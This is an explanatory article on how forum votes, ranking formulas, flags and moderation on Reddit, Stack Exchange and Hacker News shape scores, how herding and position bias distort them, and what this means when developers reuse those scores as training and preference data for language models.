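# How forum voting and flagging shape the text and preferences language models learn from

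## How votes, flags and moderators decide what a forum shows

Reddit, Stack Exchange and Hacker News are websites where people post questions, links, answers and comments, and other users vote them up or down. Reddit has many thousands of communities, called subreddits, each with its own topic. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, the best known of which is Stack Overflow, a site for programmers. Hacker News is a single forum for people in technology, owned by the investment firm Y Combinator. All three receive far more text than anyone could read, and its order depends mostly on votes and, to a lesser extent, on users' complaints and the decisions of moderators, many of whom are volunteers.

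Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text, and their developers also treat forum votes as free human judgments of text. But forums collect votes to arrange a page, and the way they do so affects what the vote counts mean when developers reuse them.

### The score

The number beside a post is its score, roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes. A user's karma is the sum of the scores on everything they have posted. Stack Exchange has a similar running total, called reputation, in which different kinds of vote are worth different points.

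The scores that forums display match the votes only roughly. Hacker News tells its users that karma will not match the votes exactly, because anti-abuse software discards some of them. Reddit used to show separate totals of upvotes and downvotes, but deliberately made both inexact to confuse spammers. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports that the company said at the time that the difference between the two totals was accurate. In July 2014, Reddit replaced the totals with a "semi-accurate" points system. Its administrators have since maintained that the rankings are correct even where the displayed scores are not.

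Sites also differ in who can vote and whether downvoting carries a penalty. On Reddit it carries none. On Stack Overflow, according to the site's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009), users lost some reputation when they cast a downvote and could cast no more than 30 votes a day, so downvotes were probably much rarer than on Reddit. For most of the site's history, users also needed 15 reputation points to vote up and 125 to vote down, until Stack Overflow (2025) introduced "free votes" for people below those thresholds. Hacker News doesn't allow downvotes on stories. Users with enough karma can downvote comments, but never direct replies to their own posts. A score of 5 can therefore reflect quite different mixtures of approval and disapproval, depending on the site.

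### From score to order

The simplest way to order a page is to put the highest score first. For news this works badly, since yesterday's posts have had longer to collect votes. Reddit's answer was an order called "hot". Reddit once published its code, and Blender, the free 3D-graphics project, adapted the formula for a site of its own. For a post with score s, submitted t seconds after a fixed moment in December 2005, Reddit's part of that code gives:

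hot = sign(s) × log₁₀(max(|s|, 1)) + t / 45,000

The logarithm gives the first few votes the most effect. Rising from 1 point to 10 lifts a post as far as rising from 1,000 to 10,000. The second term adds one unit for every 45,000 seconds, or 12.5 hours, so a tenfold lead in score offsets 12.5 hours of age. A post with 100 points ties with a post that has 10 points and went up 12.5 hours later. Posts sink as they age because newer posts start higher. A post's own value does not fall with age, because t is fixed at submission.

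That formula describes Reddit's past ranking better than its current one, which is proprietary. Even in Reddit's open-source code, the front page used an adjusted version that kept busy communities from crowding out quiet ones, according to the documentation of mitodl, a project built on that code. In their 2026 audit, *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues studied r/popular, a feed of trending posts that Reddit shows to visitors with or without an account. They found that the number of comments, together with recent commenting and voting, best predicted which posts climbed and how long they stayed. People who comment on a post to attack it may therefore help it rise.

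Hacker News lets a story's value decay outright. Shirriff (2013), in *How Hacker News ranking really works*, collected the top 60 stories every minute for several days and found that their order mostly fitted the published formula:

rank value = (votes − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

Every story eventually sinks because the exponent on age is larger than the one on votes. A ten-hour-old story with 101 votes scores 0.45, just below a two-hour-old story with 10 votes, which scores 0.48. The last factor, the penalty, explains most of the exceptions. On average, about 20% of front-page stories and 38% of second-page stories carried a penalty. A penalty of 0.4 has the same effect as counting each vote as about 0.3 votes. The site automatically penalised stories that had at least 40 comments and more comments than upvotes, which it treats as a sign of a quarrel. One article fell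 from fifth place to twenty-second at its fortieth comment. Shirriff could not tell from outside which of the other penalties came from moderators and which came from users' flags. Shirriff's own article about penalties was later penalised and fell off the front page because software that looks for organised voting had misfired.

Comments pose a different problem. They compete within one discussion, where the trouble is less their age than the small number of votes most of them get. Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, set out why the two obvious methods fail. Sorting by score puts an item with 5,500 upvotes and 4,500 downvotes above one with 600 and 400, although a larger share of voters liked the second. Sorting by the share of upvotes puts an item with two upvotes and nothing else above one with 100 upvotes and a single downvote. Miller proposed to treat the votes so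 far as a sample from all the votes an item might get, and to rank each item by a cautious estimate of its true share of upvotes. That estimate is the lower end of a confidence interval which the statistician Edwin B. Wilson published in 1927:

lower bound = [ p + z²/2n − z × √( (p(1 − p) + z²/4n) / n ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of votes, p is the share that are upvotes, and z sets the degree of caution. Miller used 1.96, the usual value for 95% confidence. Reddit adopted the method in 2009 under the name "best". *The confidence sort in pure Python (from Reddit's codebase)* (amix, 2016) rewrites a version of Reddit's code that uses a less cautious value of about 1.28, which corresponds to 80% confidence.

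A comment with 60 upvotes and 10 downvotes ranks above one with 5 upvotes and no downvotes by raw score, 50 to 5, but below it by share of upvotes, 86% to 100%. The Wilson bound puts the comment with more votes first, 0.757 to 0.566. For the comment without downvotes, p = 1, so the formula reduces to n/(n + z²), which is 5/(5 + 3.84) when z is 1.96. The table adds two more comments, from an example that the cartoonist Randall Munroe used to explain the system to Reddit's users.

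| Votes | Score | Share of upvotes | Wilson bound, z = 1.96 | Wilson bound, z = 1.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 up, 0 down | 5 | 100% | 0.566 | 0.753 |
| 60 up, 10 down | 50 | 86% | 0.757 | 0.795 |
| 10 up, 1 down | 9 | 91% | 0.623 | 0.740 |
| 40 up, 20 down | 20 | 67% | 0.541 | 0.585 |

Score and the Wilson bound rank the same comment first in the first pair, but by very different margins. The small comment would need 46 more upvotes to overtake the other on score, but only two to overtake it on the Wilson bound at Reddit's setting. The methods disagree on Munroe's pair, where the comment with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes has the higher score but the smaller Wilson bound. The choice of z also affects the ranking. The comment with five upvotes and no downvotes ranks above the one with 10 upvotes and one downvote at Reddit's setting, but below it at Miller's.

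Reddit's "best" comment sorting was meant to make good comments visible even when they were posted late in a discussion. The discussion site LessWrong cited the same benefit when it copied the system, in *New "Best" comment sorting system*. Stack Overflow considered the method in 2009 but doubted it would suit the site, because few questions attracted more than 30 answers, voting was lighter than on Reddit, and users might not understand why an answer with a lower score ranked above one with a higher score. It kept sorting answers by plain score. Separately from the votes, the person who asked a question can mark one answer as accepted. This reflects one reader's judgment, often after trying the solution, and the accepted answer may not be the one with the highest score.

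The order of comments matters because readers do not reach the bottom. Glenski and Weninger note that Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default, though popular posts often draw thousands. Reddit ranks each comment only against other replies to the same parent, so a reply deep in a thread can have a higher score than the comment it answers. Users vote on the comments they can see, and they see the current scores when they vote, so a comment's visibility and current score both affect its later score.

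### What a flag sets in motion

Users vote on how high a post should appear on the page, and they flag posts they think should not be there. Reddit calls a flag a report. A reported post goes into a queue, where the subreddit's moderators approve or remove it. Moderators can also write rules that automatically remove posts before anyone reports them.

On Hacker News, user flags can demote or hide a story before any moderator acts. Users with a little more than 30 karma see a "flag" link. The site's moderator dang has explained that flags first push a story down the ranking, and enough of them "kill" it, which closes it to new comments and hides it from everyone who has not turned on "showdead". Altman (2014), in *An Update on Hacker News*, adds that moderators review flagged posts and take the flagging privilege away from people who misuse it. In 2015 the site introduced a "vouch" link, the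 inverse of a flag, and the software restores a dead post when enough users vouch for it (Altman, 2015, *Two HN Announcements*). The announcement explained that banned accounts sometimes post good comments, filters make mistakes, and users sometimes flag unfairly.

Stack Exchange gives users more moderation powers as their reputation grows. On its established sites, a user can flag a post at 15 reputation, vote to close a question at 3,000, and vote to delete a question that has been closed for two days at 10,000. Moderators can delete any post immediately. Since reputation comes mainly from other users' votes, users whose past posts were well received have the most say over which posts survive.

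Four outcomes are easy to confuse, partly because the sites use the same words differently.

Moderators or automatic rules remove posts. Reddit replaces the text of a removed post with "[removed]". Stack Exchange calls removal deletion, and *A guide to moderating PMSE as a member of the community*, written for its project-management site, explains that only users with high reputation can still see a deleted post. The closest equivalent on Hacker News is a dead post.

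Deletion by a post's author is separate from moderation and doesn't show what moderators thought of the post. Hacker News keeps the two strictly apart. *Analyzing HN moderation & censorship* (DeVault, 2017) quotes the site's moderator, who told DeVault that the staff lower the rank of sensational posts, bury duplicates and kill spam, but "never delete a post unless the author asks us to."

Votes alone can hide a comment. Reddit collapses comments whose score falls below a threshold, though readers can click to open them. Hacker News shows downvoted comments in fainter type. Briefly in 2014, its software also killed comments with enough downvotes, but the site reversed the change after users objected that it punished unpopular opinions too harshly.

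Questions on Stack Exchange can be closed, which means they take no new answers but "can still be edited and commented on" (Stack Overflow, *I Move to Close This Question*, 2008). The post describes closing as a check by experienced users on ordinary votes, and a question with a high score can still be closed. For years Stack Overflow closed questions that asked for opinions or had no single right answer. In February 2026 it opened an experiment with such questions to all its users (Stack Overflow, 2026), but the older archive has fewer of them than programmers wanted to ask.

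### What a data dump contains

Researchers and developers rarely see this process because they work from a data dump, a bulk copy of a forum's public record. Stack Exchange has published its own dumps, and many researchers have relied on Pushshift, an archive of Reddit built by outsiders. A dump typically includes each post's text, time of posting and score when it was copied, which for an old post is close to the final score. If a moderator removed a post before the archive copied it, "[removed]" appears in place of the text. Chan and colleagues found such comments in Pushshift's data and could only presume that a moderator or a bot had removed them.

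The score in a dump is usually upvotes minus downvotes, which does not show whether a comment pleased every voter or divided them almost evenly. A comment with a score of 50 may have 50 upvotes and no downvotes, 60 and 10, or 500 and 450. At Reddit's setting, the Wilson bounds for these three are 0.968, 0.795 and 0.506.

Dumps also leave out who voted. Stack Exchange dates each vote only to the day, and Reddit gives only the total for a comment, so the order in which the votes arrived is lost. Dumps don't preserve the page as the voter saw it either. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) point out in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* that a voter on Stack Exchange sees the current score, the author's reputation and badges, and the answer's position among the others, any of which may sway the vote. Chan and colleagues had to record the r/popular feed themselves, every two minutes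 for about eleven months, to find out where posts had ranked.

The score also leaves out readers who did not vote. Miller observed that many people who find something mediocre never rate it, so viewing an item without voting is evidence about its quality. Without a count of readers, a post that scored 3 after five people read it looks the same as one that scored 3 after five thousand did.

Most of the votes in these archives are old. Programmers asked 1,304 questions on Stack Overflow in July 2026, down from 207,000 in March 2014, according to Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026). So the rules of ten or fifteen years ago still shape much of what a model can learn from the site.

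### How votes reach a language model

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each word in a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, from the words before it. Much of that text comes from the open web, and a good part of the web is junk. Many developers therefore train a quality classifier, a small model that scores web pages by how closely they resemble examples chosen as good, and drop the pages that score low.

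A pretrained model can continue a text, but it does not reliably give the kind of answer that people want. To improve its answers, developers use preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same question and a label marking the preferred one. They use many such pairs to train a reward model, which assigns a score to any answer. They then use the scores to train another model or to choose among its answers. Some papers call the reward model a preference model.

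Votes can affect a language model's training data at three points. Most directly, a developer can keep forum posts, or the web pages they link to, if the posts score above some threshold. A developer can also use well-rated posts as the good examples for a quality classifier, so one forum's voters help decide which other web pages a model is trained on, including pages nobody voted on. Finally, a developer can pair two answers to the same Stack Exchange question, or two comments under the same Reddit post, and label the higher-scoring one "preferred", although perhaps no voter compared the two.

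## How early votes and page position change later votes

Two equally good comments can end with very different scores because one got an upvote in its first few minutes. Readers who see the higher score may be readier to upvote the comment themselves, which is called herding. On a site that sorts by votes, the early upvote also moves the comment up the page, where more people read it and can vote on it. This effect is called position bias.

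Position bias can greatly change a comment's score without changing anyone's opinion of it. If 80% of voters upvote a comment and the rest downvote it, it gains 0.6 points per vote on average, so its score will be near 6 after ten votes and near 60 after a hundred.

### What herding could do on its own

The Pólya urn model shows how far herding could go if voters ignored content. The count starts at one upvote and one downvote, and each new voter votes up with a probability equal to the current share of upvotes. The first voter is therefore equally likely to vote up or down. If that voter votes up, the share of upvotes rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and so does the probability that the next voter votes up.

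The chance that two new votes are both upvotes is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both are downvotes is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. More generally, a particular sequence of n votes with k upvotes has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the chance of exactly k upvotes is 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. As votes accumulate, the share of upvotes settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so an item is as likely to finish with 90–100% upvotes as with 45–55%.

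If the item gets one early upvote, so that it starts with two upvotes and one downvote, its expected final share of upvotes rises from 50% to about 67%. The chance that most votes are upvotes rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance that more than 90% are rises from 10% to 19%. But if an item already has 50 upvotes and 50 downvotes, one more upvote raises the expected final share only from 50% to 50.5%.

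Real votes vary less than this because voters also respond to what they read. Suppose a voter votes up with probability (1 − w)q + w × (share of upvotes so far), where q is the share of readers who would vote up if they judged alone and w is the weight they give to earlier votes. As long as w is less than 1, the share of upvotes drifts back towards q. With both q and w at 1/2, the item with the extra upvote has an expected share of 0.53 when it has 100 votes, but 0.63 when it has only five. Most posts and comments get few votes, so readers' own judgments often have little chance to offset a random early vote.

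Experiments outside forums have found the same kind of amplification. *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the "Music Lab" studies of Salganik and colleagues, in which listeners could see how popular each song was, and small differences in quality grew into very large differences in downloads. In a later version, Salganik and Watts showed listeners an inverted popularity ranking, and songs falsely shown as popular became popular over time.

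### Random votes on a site sorted by time

It is hard to distinguish herding from quality in ordinary voting records, because a good comment tends to attract upvotes both early and late. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) solved this problem by randomly assigning each new comment an upvote, a downvote or no vote as soon as a user posted it. They followed 101,281 comments over five months on a news-discussion site that they could not name for legal reasons. According to a press report on the Observatório da Imprensa site, 4,049 comments got an upvote, 1,942 got a downvote, and the rest served as controls.

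If a comment had a randomly assigned upvote, the next person to see it was 32% more likely to vote it up, and no more or less likely to vote it down. These comments finished with ratings 25% higher on average and, MIT News reports, were 30% more likely to reach a very high rating.

Downvotes had no such lasting effect. Some readers added another downvote, but others upvoted, apparently to correct a judgment they thought unfair. In Taylor's summary, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, the two responses cancel out in the final ratings. Sipos and colleagues saw a similar urge to correct in Amazon's product reviews, which drew more votes when they were ranked in the wrong place.

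The site listed comments by time, so a random upvote could not move a comment up the page. That makes the 25% gain good evidence of herding without position bias. Some of the extra votes may not have come from changed opinions, since the random votes also drew attention to comments and led more people to vote. Taylor and his co-authors checked whether an upvote simply attracted people who usually vote up. They found little sign of this. Instead, the same groups of users cast a larger share of upvotes, so changed opinions account for at least part of the effect.

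The researchers found herding in politics, culture and society, and business, but not in economics, IT, "fun" or general news. Herding also depended on whether the opinion came from someone the reader had marked as a friend or an enemy on the site. Because the researchers didn't find herding in IT, the 25% figure may not apply to programmers' forums.

People seem largely unaware of the effect. Glenski and Weninger cite a survey in which Reddit users said that other people's votes had little influence on their own.

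### Random votes on Reddit

On Reddit, a vote changes both a post's displayed score and its position on the page. Glenski and Weninger tested the combined effect between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post on the site and randomly assigned it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, with any vote cast after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later, the program recorded the post's score, and the researchers excluded their own vote.

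Across 93,019 posts, an upvote raised the final score by 11.02% on average and a downvote lowered it by 5.15%. These averages depend heavily on a few very successful posts, since at least half of all posts ended with 2 points or fewer. In an earlier report on the same posts, *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), Glenski, Johnston and Weninger found that an upvote left the median score at 2, while a downvote lowered it to 1.

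The upvote made the largest difference at the highest scores. Upvoted posts were 7.9% more likely than untouched ones to reach 1,000 points and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. These are relative increases in a small chance, but posts with such scores fill Reddit's busiest pages. A downvote did not reduce a post's chance of reaching them. An upvote an hour after posting worked nearly as well as an immediate one.

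Position on the page probably explains much of the gain. Under Reddit's published "hot" formula, the first upvote from another user takes a post from 1 point to 2, which raises its rank as much as posting it 3.8 hours later would. Glenski and Weninger also attribute most of the gain to visibility, because most Reddit votes are upvotes and extra readers therefore tend to raise a score. Their experiment cannot show how much of the 11% came from position and how much from herding, since every random vote affected both.

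In a parallel experiment on 96,486 comments, a random upvote did not clearly raise the average score, but a random downvote lowered it by 37.4%. Downvoted comments were also 46.6% less likely to reach a very high score. Upvotes did show a small benefit in tests that compare the whole range of scores and so depend less on a few extreme values. This benefit shrank as the delay grew and was no longer significant after an hour.

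The figures for comments are less reliable than those for posts. The program should have assigned comments to the three groups in equal numbers, but 35,704 had an upvote, 31,830 a downvote and 28,952 neither. Chance would almost never produce an imbalance this large. Either the assignment was not fully random or comments dropped out of the groups at different rates, and either could distort the comparison. The three groups of posts were almost equal in size.

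### Why the two sites disagree about downvotes

Readers on the unnamed site made up for a random downvote, but on Reddit its negative effect lasted. Glenski and colleagues at first called the reason for this difference unclear. Several possible explanations fit the evidence poorly.

Timing does not explain why the two experiments found different effects from downvotes. Comments on the unnamed site received their random votes immediately, while many of the random votes on Reddit came later, but immediate downvotes on Reddit also lowered the scores of both posts and comments. The unnamed site's experiment covered only comments, but this does not explain the difference either, because downvotes on Reddit lowered comment scores more than post scores.

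Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, suggested to MIT News that the unnamed site might simply have had a positive culture, in which people readily helped a downvoted comment recover. That may be part of the reason, but most votes on Reddit are upvotes too. Chance may also explain the result, since an experiment with 1,942 downvoted comments could easily miss a loss of 5%. It would be less likely to miss a loss of 37%, given that about twice as many upvoted comments were enough to detect a gain of 25%.

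Page order is a better explanation. On a page sorted by time, a downvoted comment stays where it was and the next reader can correct the vote, but on Reddit it moves down the page. A new comment starts with its author's automatic upvote, which gives it a Wilson bound of 0.378 at the setting in Reddit's code. One downvote cuts that to 0.164, below every sibling that has had no votes from other users. In a long discussion, the comment may then fall outside the 200 that Reddit shows by default, so the people who might have upvoted it never see it.

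This could also explain why upvotes had so little effect on Reddit's comments. The program chose comments from posts that were just becoming popular, so most of the comments were probably on display already. An upvote could add little to their visibility, but a downvote could take it away. Glenski and Weninger did not record each comment's position on the page, so they could not test this explanation.

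Friendship may also have mattered, because the unnamed site had a network of friends who could help one another and Reddit had almost nothing similar. In more than 99.9% of the Reddit comments that Glenski and Weninger examined, the writer was replying to someone they had never replied to before. The sites differed in both order and friendship, so comparing them cannot show how much each contributed.

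Experiments that varied the order of items give direct evidence that position matters. Lerman and Hogg asked people to read and rate posts in different orders. Random order gave the least biased ratings, while sorting by popularity gave inconsistent results because small early differences determined which posts people saw. In a later experiment with paid participants, Hogg and Lerman found that visible votes affected an item's popularity about half as much as its position or content did.

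A link's success on Reddit can depend on who happens to see it. Gilbert, whose work Dev and colleagues cite, found that users overlooked 52% of the site's most popular links the first time someone submitted them. The links were the same when resubmitted, but the title, time of day and first few voters may have differed.

Early comments have an advantage, partly because they have longer to collect votes. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024), a study of Reddit's mental-health communities, compares real votes with a simulation in which voters arrive at a steady rate and choose at random among the comments posted so far. Early comments did well in the simulation, but the first 30% of real comments did even better, so extra time explains only part of their lead. Herding, page position, or better writing by the people who reply first could explain the rest.

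### Separating the causes on Stack Exchange

Stack Exchange sites sort answers by score, so an answer's score and position usually change together. Dev and colleagues tried to separate the effects of score and position on later votes without running an experiment. They also measured reputation bias, the extra votes an answer gets because of its author's standing. Their records, from September 2017, covered about 210,000 answers on the English site, 529,000 on Super User (a site for computer users), and 1.16 million on Math.

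Ordinary regression is the obvious way to estimate how later votes rise with early votes, position or reputation, but it does not account for an answer's quality. A good answer earns upvotes in its first hour and more in its second year because it is good, yet in the regression this whole correlation is counted as the influence of the early votes.

Dev and colleagues therefore used instrumental variables. An instrument is something that changes the suspected cause but has no other connection with the outcome. Economists studying how education affects earnings have used distance from a college as an instrument, because living near a college makes people more likely to attend but should not otherwise affect their pay.

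For herding and position, the instruments were how soon an answer followed the question and whether it came first, second or later. Early answers have more time to collect early votes, whatever their quality. The researchers marked the moment when 5% of all the votes on a question's answers had come in, and noted each answer's score and position at that point. They then ran two regressions in turn:

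1. Predict each answer's early score and early position from the timing of the answer and its author's reputation.
2. Estimate how the votes cast after that moment depend on the predicted score and predicted position, again allowing for reputation.

The predictions contain only the part of an answer's early success that timing and reputation explain. If timing has no other link to later votes, hidden quality is no longer counted as herding. The table compares the estimates from the two methods. Larger numbers mean a stronger effect, but early votes and position have different units, so the table does not show which matters more.

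| Site | Early votes, ordinary regression | Early votes, instruments | Position, ordinary regression | Position, instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.803 | 0.442 | 0.215 | 0.401 |
| Math | 0.802 | 0.359 | 0.470 | 0.483 |
| Super User | 1.814 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 1.209 |

Ordinary regression overstated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. It understated the effect of position by a factor of 1.9 on English and 1.4 on Super User, but hardly at all on Math. The two errors are probably connected. Good answers have high early scores, so the regression attributes much of the effect of quality to early votes. Because early votes also determine position, it attributes some of the effect of position to them as well.

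The instrument for reputation was the popularity of the questions that an author had answered before. Stack Exchange awards gold, silver and bronze badges and shows them beside a user's name. Someone who happened to answer a widely read question will have more badges than an equally able person who answered an obscure one. Badges affected votes much more than the reputation score did. Gold badges, the rarest, had two to three times the effect of the others, and ordinary regression understated their effect by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2.

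That last result is harder to explain. Able people earn more badges and also write better answers, so ordinary regression should make badges look more influential than they are. The opposite result may come from imprecise data. The researchers counted the badges an author had when posting, but later voters may have seen more, and errors of this kind usually weaken an estimate. Or the instrument may be faulty, since people who choose popular questions may also write in a way that voters like.

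The same doubt applies to timing. A quick answer may be shorter than a slow one, and a late answer may improve on those already there. If so, timing also affects later votes through quality, and the method fails. Dev and colleagues acknowledge that no test of the data can rule this out. They also had to assume that positions stayed fixed after the early period and that voters used the default order. They interpret the position estimates as if a larger number means a higher place, although their worked example gives the top answer the number 1. The study is reasonable evidence that raw correlations exaggerate herding, but its exact ratios are less secure than the results of a randomized experiment. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) proposes a way to remove herding and position bias from scores together.

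### A random experiment that found no herding

Wachs and colleagues ran a randomized experiment on Stack Overflow from June to October 2022. They gave some new questions one or two anonymous upvotes and left others alone, for a final sample of 22,856 questions. Within four weeks, the questions they upvoted had about 12 more views on average than the control questions, which averaged 75. Among the control questions, 55.8% got a new answer, and the rate was 8.9 percentage points higher among the questions they upvoted.

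But votes from other users did not increase. The average score of an untreated question rose by 0.07 in four weeks, and the estimated effect of treatment, excluding the experimental upvotes themselves, was −0.009, with a standard error of 0.013. A 25% gain on 0.07 would be about 0.018, slightly above the top of the 95% range, about 0.016, so herding as strong as on the unnamed site is unlikely here.

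The experiment does not show that Stack Overflow's voters ignore earlier votes. It measured upvotes minus downvotes, so extra readers could have added equal numbers of each without changing the result. Users had also deleted many questions before the final count, and the control group lost a larger share of its questions than the treated groups. If the lost control questions were mostly unpopular, the control group's remaining scores would be too high, which could hide a small effect of the upvotes.

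The result may also differ from Dev and colleagues' because people were voting on different things. Several answers share a page, and their scores determine which one readers see first, whereas a question has its own page and few of its readers vote. The finding is also consistent with the absence of herding in IT discussions on the unnamed site.

One upvote made authors 6.3% more likely to ask another question within four weeks and 12.9% more likely to answer someone else's. A second upvote had no detectable further effect. Early votes can therefore affect a forum's archive by encouraging some authors to write more, even when those votes don't change later scores.

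### Organised and purchased votes

Anyone who wants an audience can exploit these effects. Glenski and Weninger call the simplest method vote nudging. A user asks a few friends to upvote a new post, then leaves it to gather votes on its own. The early upvotes also protect the post from a stray downvote that might bury it. Buying upvotes gives a post the same head start. Users can also downvote rival posts about the same event or posts ranked just above their own.

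In vote brigading, a large group agrees to vote a post or an idea up or down. Digg, an older news site, was especially vulnerable because a post had little chance of reaching its front page unless the author had many friends to vote for it. Reddit encouraged its communities to link to one another with "no-participation" links, which let outside visitors read a discussion but not vote in it.

Small groups can have a large effect because few readers vote. Glenski and colleagues estimated that 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors voted. An early upvote does not raise the typical post's score, but it makes a very high score more likely, which is what a marketer or a political campaign wants.

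Forums can easily catch several votes from one internet address, and spam filters detect many brigades. A few votes spread over unconnected accounts are harder to spot, and Glenski and Weninger thought it was hard to say how common such votes were. The Reddit program cast about 129,000 votes in five months. The researchers checked regularly that Reddit had not blocked it and were confident that all its votes counted. The program had an advantage over real manipulators because it voted at random and never favoured one user or topic.

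Wachs and colleagues cast more than 10,000 upvotes on Stack Overflow from their own accounts, then deleted the accounts several months later, which removed the votes. A site that finds purchased votes can also remove them, but the genuine votes they attracted will remain in the score.

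## How well scores match what readers prefer and what is true

Herding and page position distort a score, but the score still carries some information. It might reflect what the voters liked, what a wider public would prefer, or what is correct, and these can differ. For example, switching off a security check often makes an error message disappear, so programmers on Stack Overflow who want the error gone upvote answers that do this. Anyone who copies the code ends up with an insecure program.

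### Who votes

In the Reddit data used in *Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023), the most active 10% of users cast 86% of the votes. The data covered 1,966,122 votes by users who had chosen to make their voting history public, on 518,798 posts in popular subreddits on subjects such as politics, science, jokes and gender. Upvotes made up 74% of the total. People who publish their votes may be unusually keen voters, so these shares could differ for Reddit as a whole.

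Since most votes are upvotes, a low score more often means that few people voted than that many disliked the post.

A score also combines the votes of people with different tastes. In a study by He and colleagues, the majority verdict on a post matched a particular user's vote 65.9% of the time, while a model that also used that user's past votes predicted it correctly 82% of the time. The researchers then used predicted votes to select two feeds of posts from r/teenagers, one based on members also active in r/Feminism and the other on members also active in r/MensRights, and the two feeds clearly differed.

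Dev and colleagues cite an earlier study by Glenski's group, which found that most Reddit users do not read the articles they vote on, so a link's score probably depends heavily on its title.

### Reddit's order against independent judgments

Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues (2018) built an online game, *GuessTheKarma*, to test whether people who judge alone agree with Reddit's ranking. Players saw two images from the same subreddit with their original titles, chose the one they preferred, and guessed which had scored higher on Reddit. They saw the scores only after choosing, and the game selected the pairs and placed each image on the left or right at random, so neither herding nor page position could favour either image.

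The images came from eight subreddits, ranging from r/photocritique, with 36,000 subscribers, to r/pics, with 18.4 million. In about a week in early 2017, 2,660 people made 20,674 judgments of 400 pairs, about 50 per pair. The researchers treated the majority's choice as the true preference. The majority chose the image with the higher Reddit score in 68.0% of pairs, with a margin of error of 4.6 percentage points, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

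Scores matched preferences much better when the two images' scores were far apart. When an image from the top 5% of its subreddit was paired with one from the bottom half, the majority preferred the higher-scoring image nearly 90% of the time. Among images in the top quarter, differences in score were a weak guide to preference. The images in most of the game's pairs were less than 20 percentile points apart, so the 68% figure partly reflects how many close pairs the researchers included.

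It also reflects how much the players disagreed. If 55% of all possible players would prefer one image, a random group of 50 will still favour the other about one time in five. In those cases, Reddit's order will look wrong if it ranks the more widely preferred image higher. Reddit's order matched the majority in about 60% of the pairs that players disagreed on most, and in about 75% of the pairs they agreed on most.

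Scores are a weaker guide to what one person will like. Glenski and colleagues reported that a player's own preference matched Reddit's order only 54.0% of the time. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the judgments in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, and their figures imply about 57%. They also calculated that one would have to poll 2.39 people about a pair of images to predict the next person's choice as well as Reddit's scores do. The scores were therefore less informative than a poll of three people, although most of the images had hundreds or thousands of votes. This assumes that whoever reads the poll treats a single opinion as weak evidence. Someone who used the poll's raw shares as the prediction would need to poll about 11 people.

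These results apply to images, which anyone can judge at a glance, and may not carry over to arguments or technical answers. Most of the players probably came from Reddit, many of them through a subreddit about web games, so they represent Reddit's readers better than they represent the general public. The figure of nearly 90% is based on few pairs. The researchers also left out pairs in which neither image had scored in the top quarter, because people who tested the game found them too hard. The players saw the images at least 18 months after they were posted, and tastes may have changed.

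### A more favourable estimate

*Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) found a fairly strong link between popularity and quality on Reddit and Hacker News. Stoddard, who later worked on GuessTheKarma, defined an article's quality as the score it would get if every article were shown to the same number of users and nobody could see earlier votes. No forum works like this, so Stoddard had to estimate quality from ordinary votes.

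For about two weeks in 2014, Stoddard recorded each article's votes and position every ten minutes. The model treats the number of new votes in each interval as random, with an average of:

expected votes = exp(quality + position effect + a × age + b × log(current score))

Because of the exponential, each term multiplies the rate at which votes arrive. The model can separate quality from position because articles change position. Suppose articles generally get a quarter as many votes per interval in 30th place as in 10th. The position term accounts for that drop. If one article gets twice as many votes as others do in the same position, wherever it appears, the quality term accounts for the difference. The numbers a and b allow for articles going stale and for herding.

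Stoddard tested the method on the Music Lab data, where its estimates could be checked. Eight groups of listeners had seen songs sorted by downloads, and a ninth had seen them in random order without download counts. Using data from only the first eight groups, the model predicted downloads in the ninth. Its predictions were too low overall but almost exactly proportional to the real figures.

The table gives the correlation between articles' rankings by score and by estimated quality. For comparison with GuessTheKarma, the last column converts each correlation into the share of random article pairs that both rankings would put in the same order. The conversion assumes that score and quality, suitably rescaled, follow a joint normal distribution.

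| Site or subreddit | Rank correlation | Approximate share of pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | 0.80 | 80% |
| r/todayilearned | 0.75 | 78% |
| r/videos and r/pics | 0.63 | 72% |
| r/news | 0.59 | 71% |
| r/worldnews | 0.54 | 69% |

The two studies found similar levels of agreement. A correlation of 0.63 corresponds to agreement on about 72% of pairs, compared with 68% in GuessTheKarma. GuessTheKarma also used many pairs with similar scores, which are harder to order than random pairs. In both studies, scores separated the best posts from the weak ones fairly well but were poor at ranking posts of similar quality.

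The remaining difference may come from what each study counted as quality. Stoddard estimated how a site's own voters would respond to an article if all articles had equal exposure. GuessTheKarma collected judgments from people who had not chosen to vote on those images. Stoddard's estimates also used the same votes as the scores, so a chance run of enthusiastic voters would raise both and make them seem to agree. Glenski and colleagues similarly object that, without independent judgments, it is unclear how well the model must fit for the scores to count as informative.

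Luck still made a large difference to individual articles. Stoddard compared Hacker News articles that entered the main ranking within half an hour of submission with exactly three upvotes. Their starting positions depended on which other articles were competing at the time. Those that started on the first page finished with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for those that started on the second page.

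### Good posts that nobody noticed

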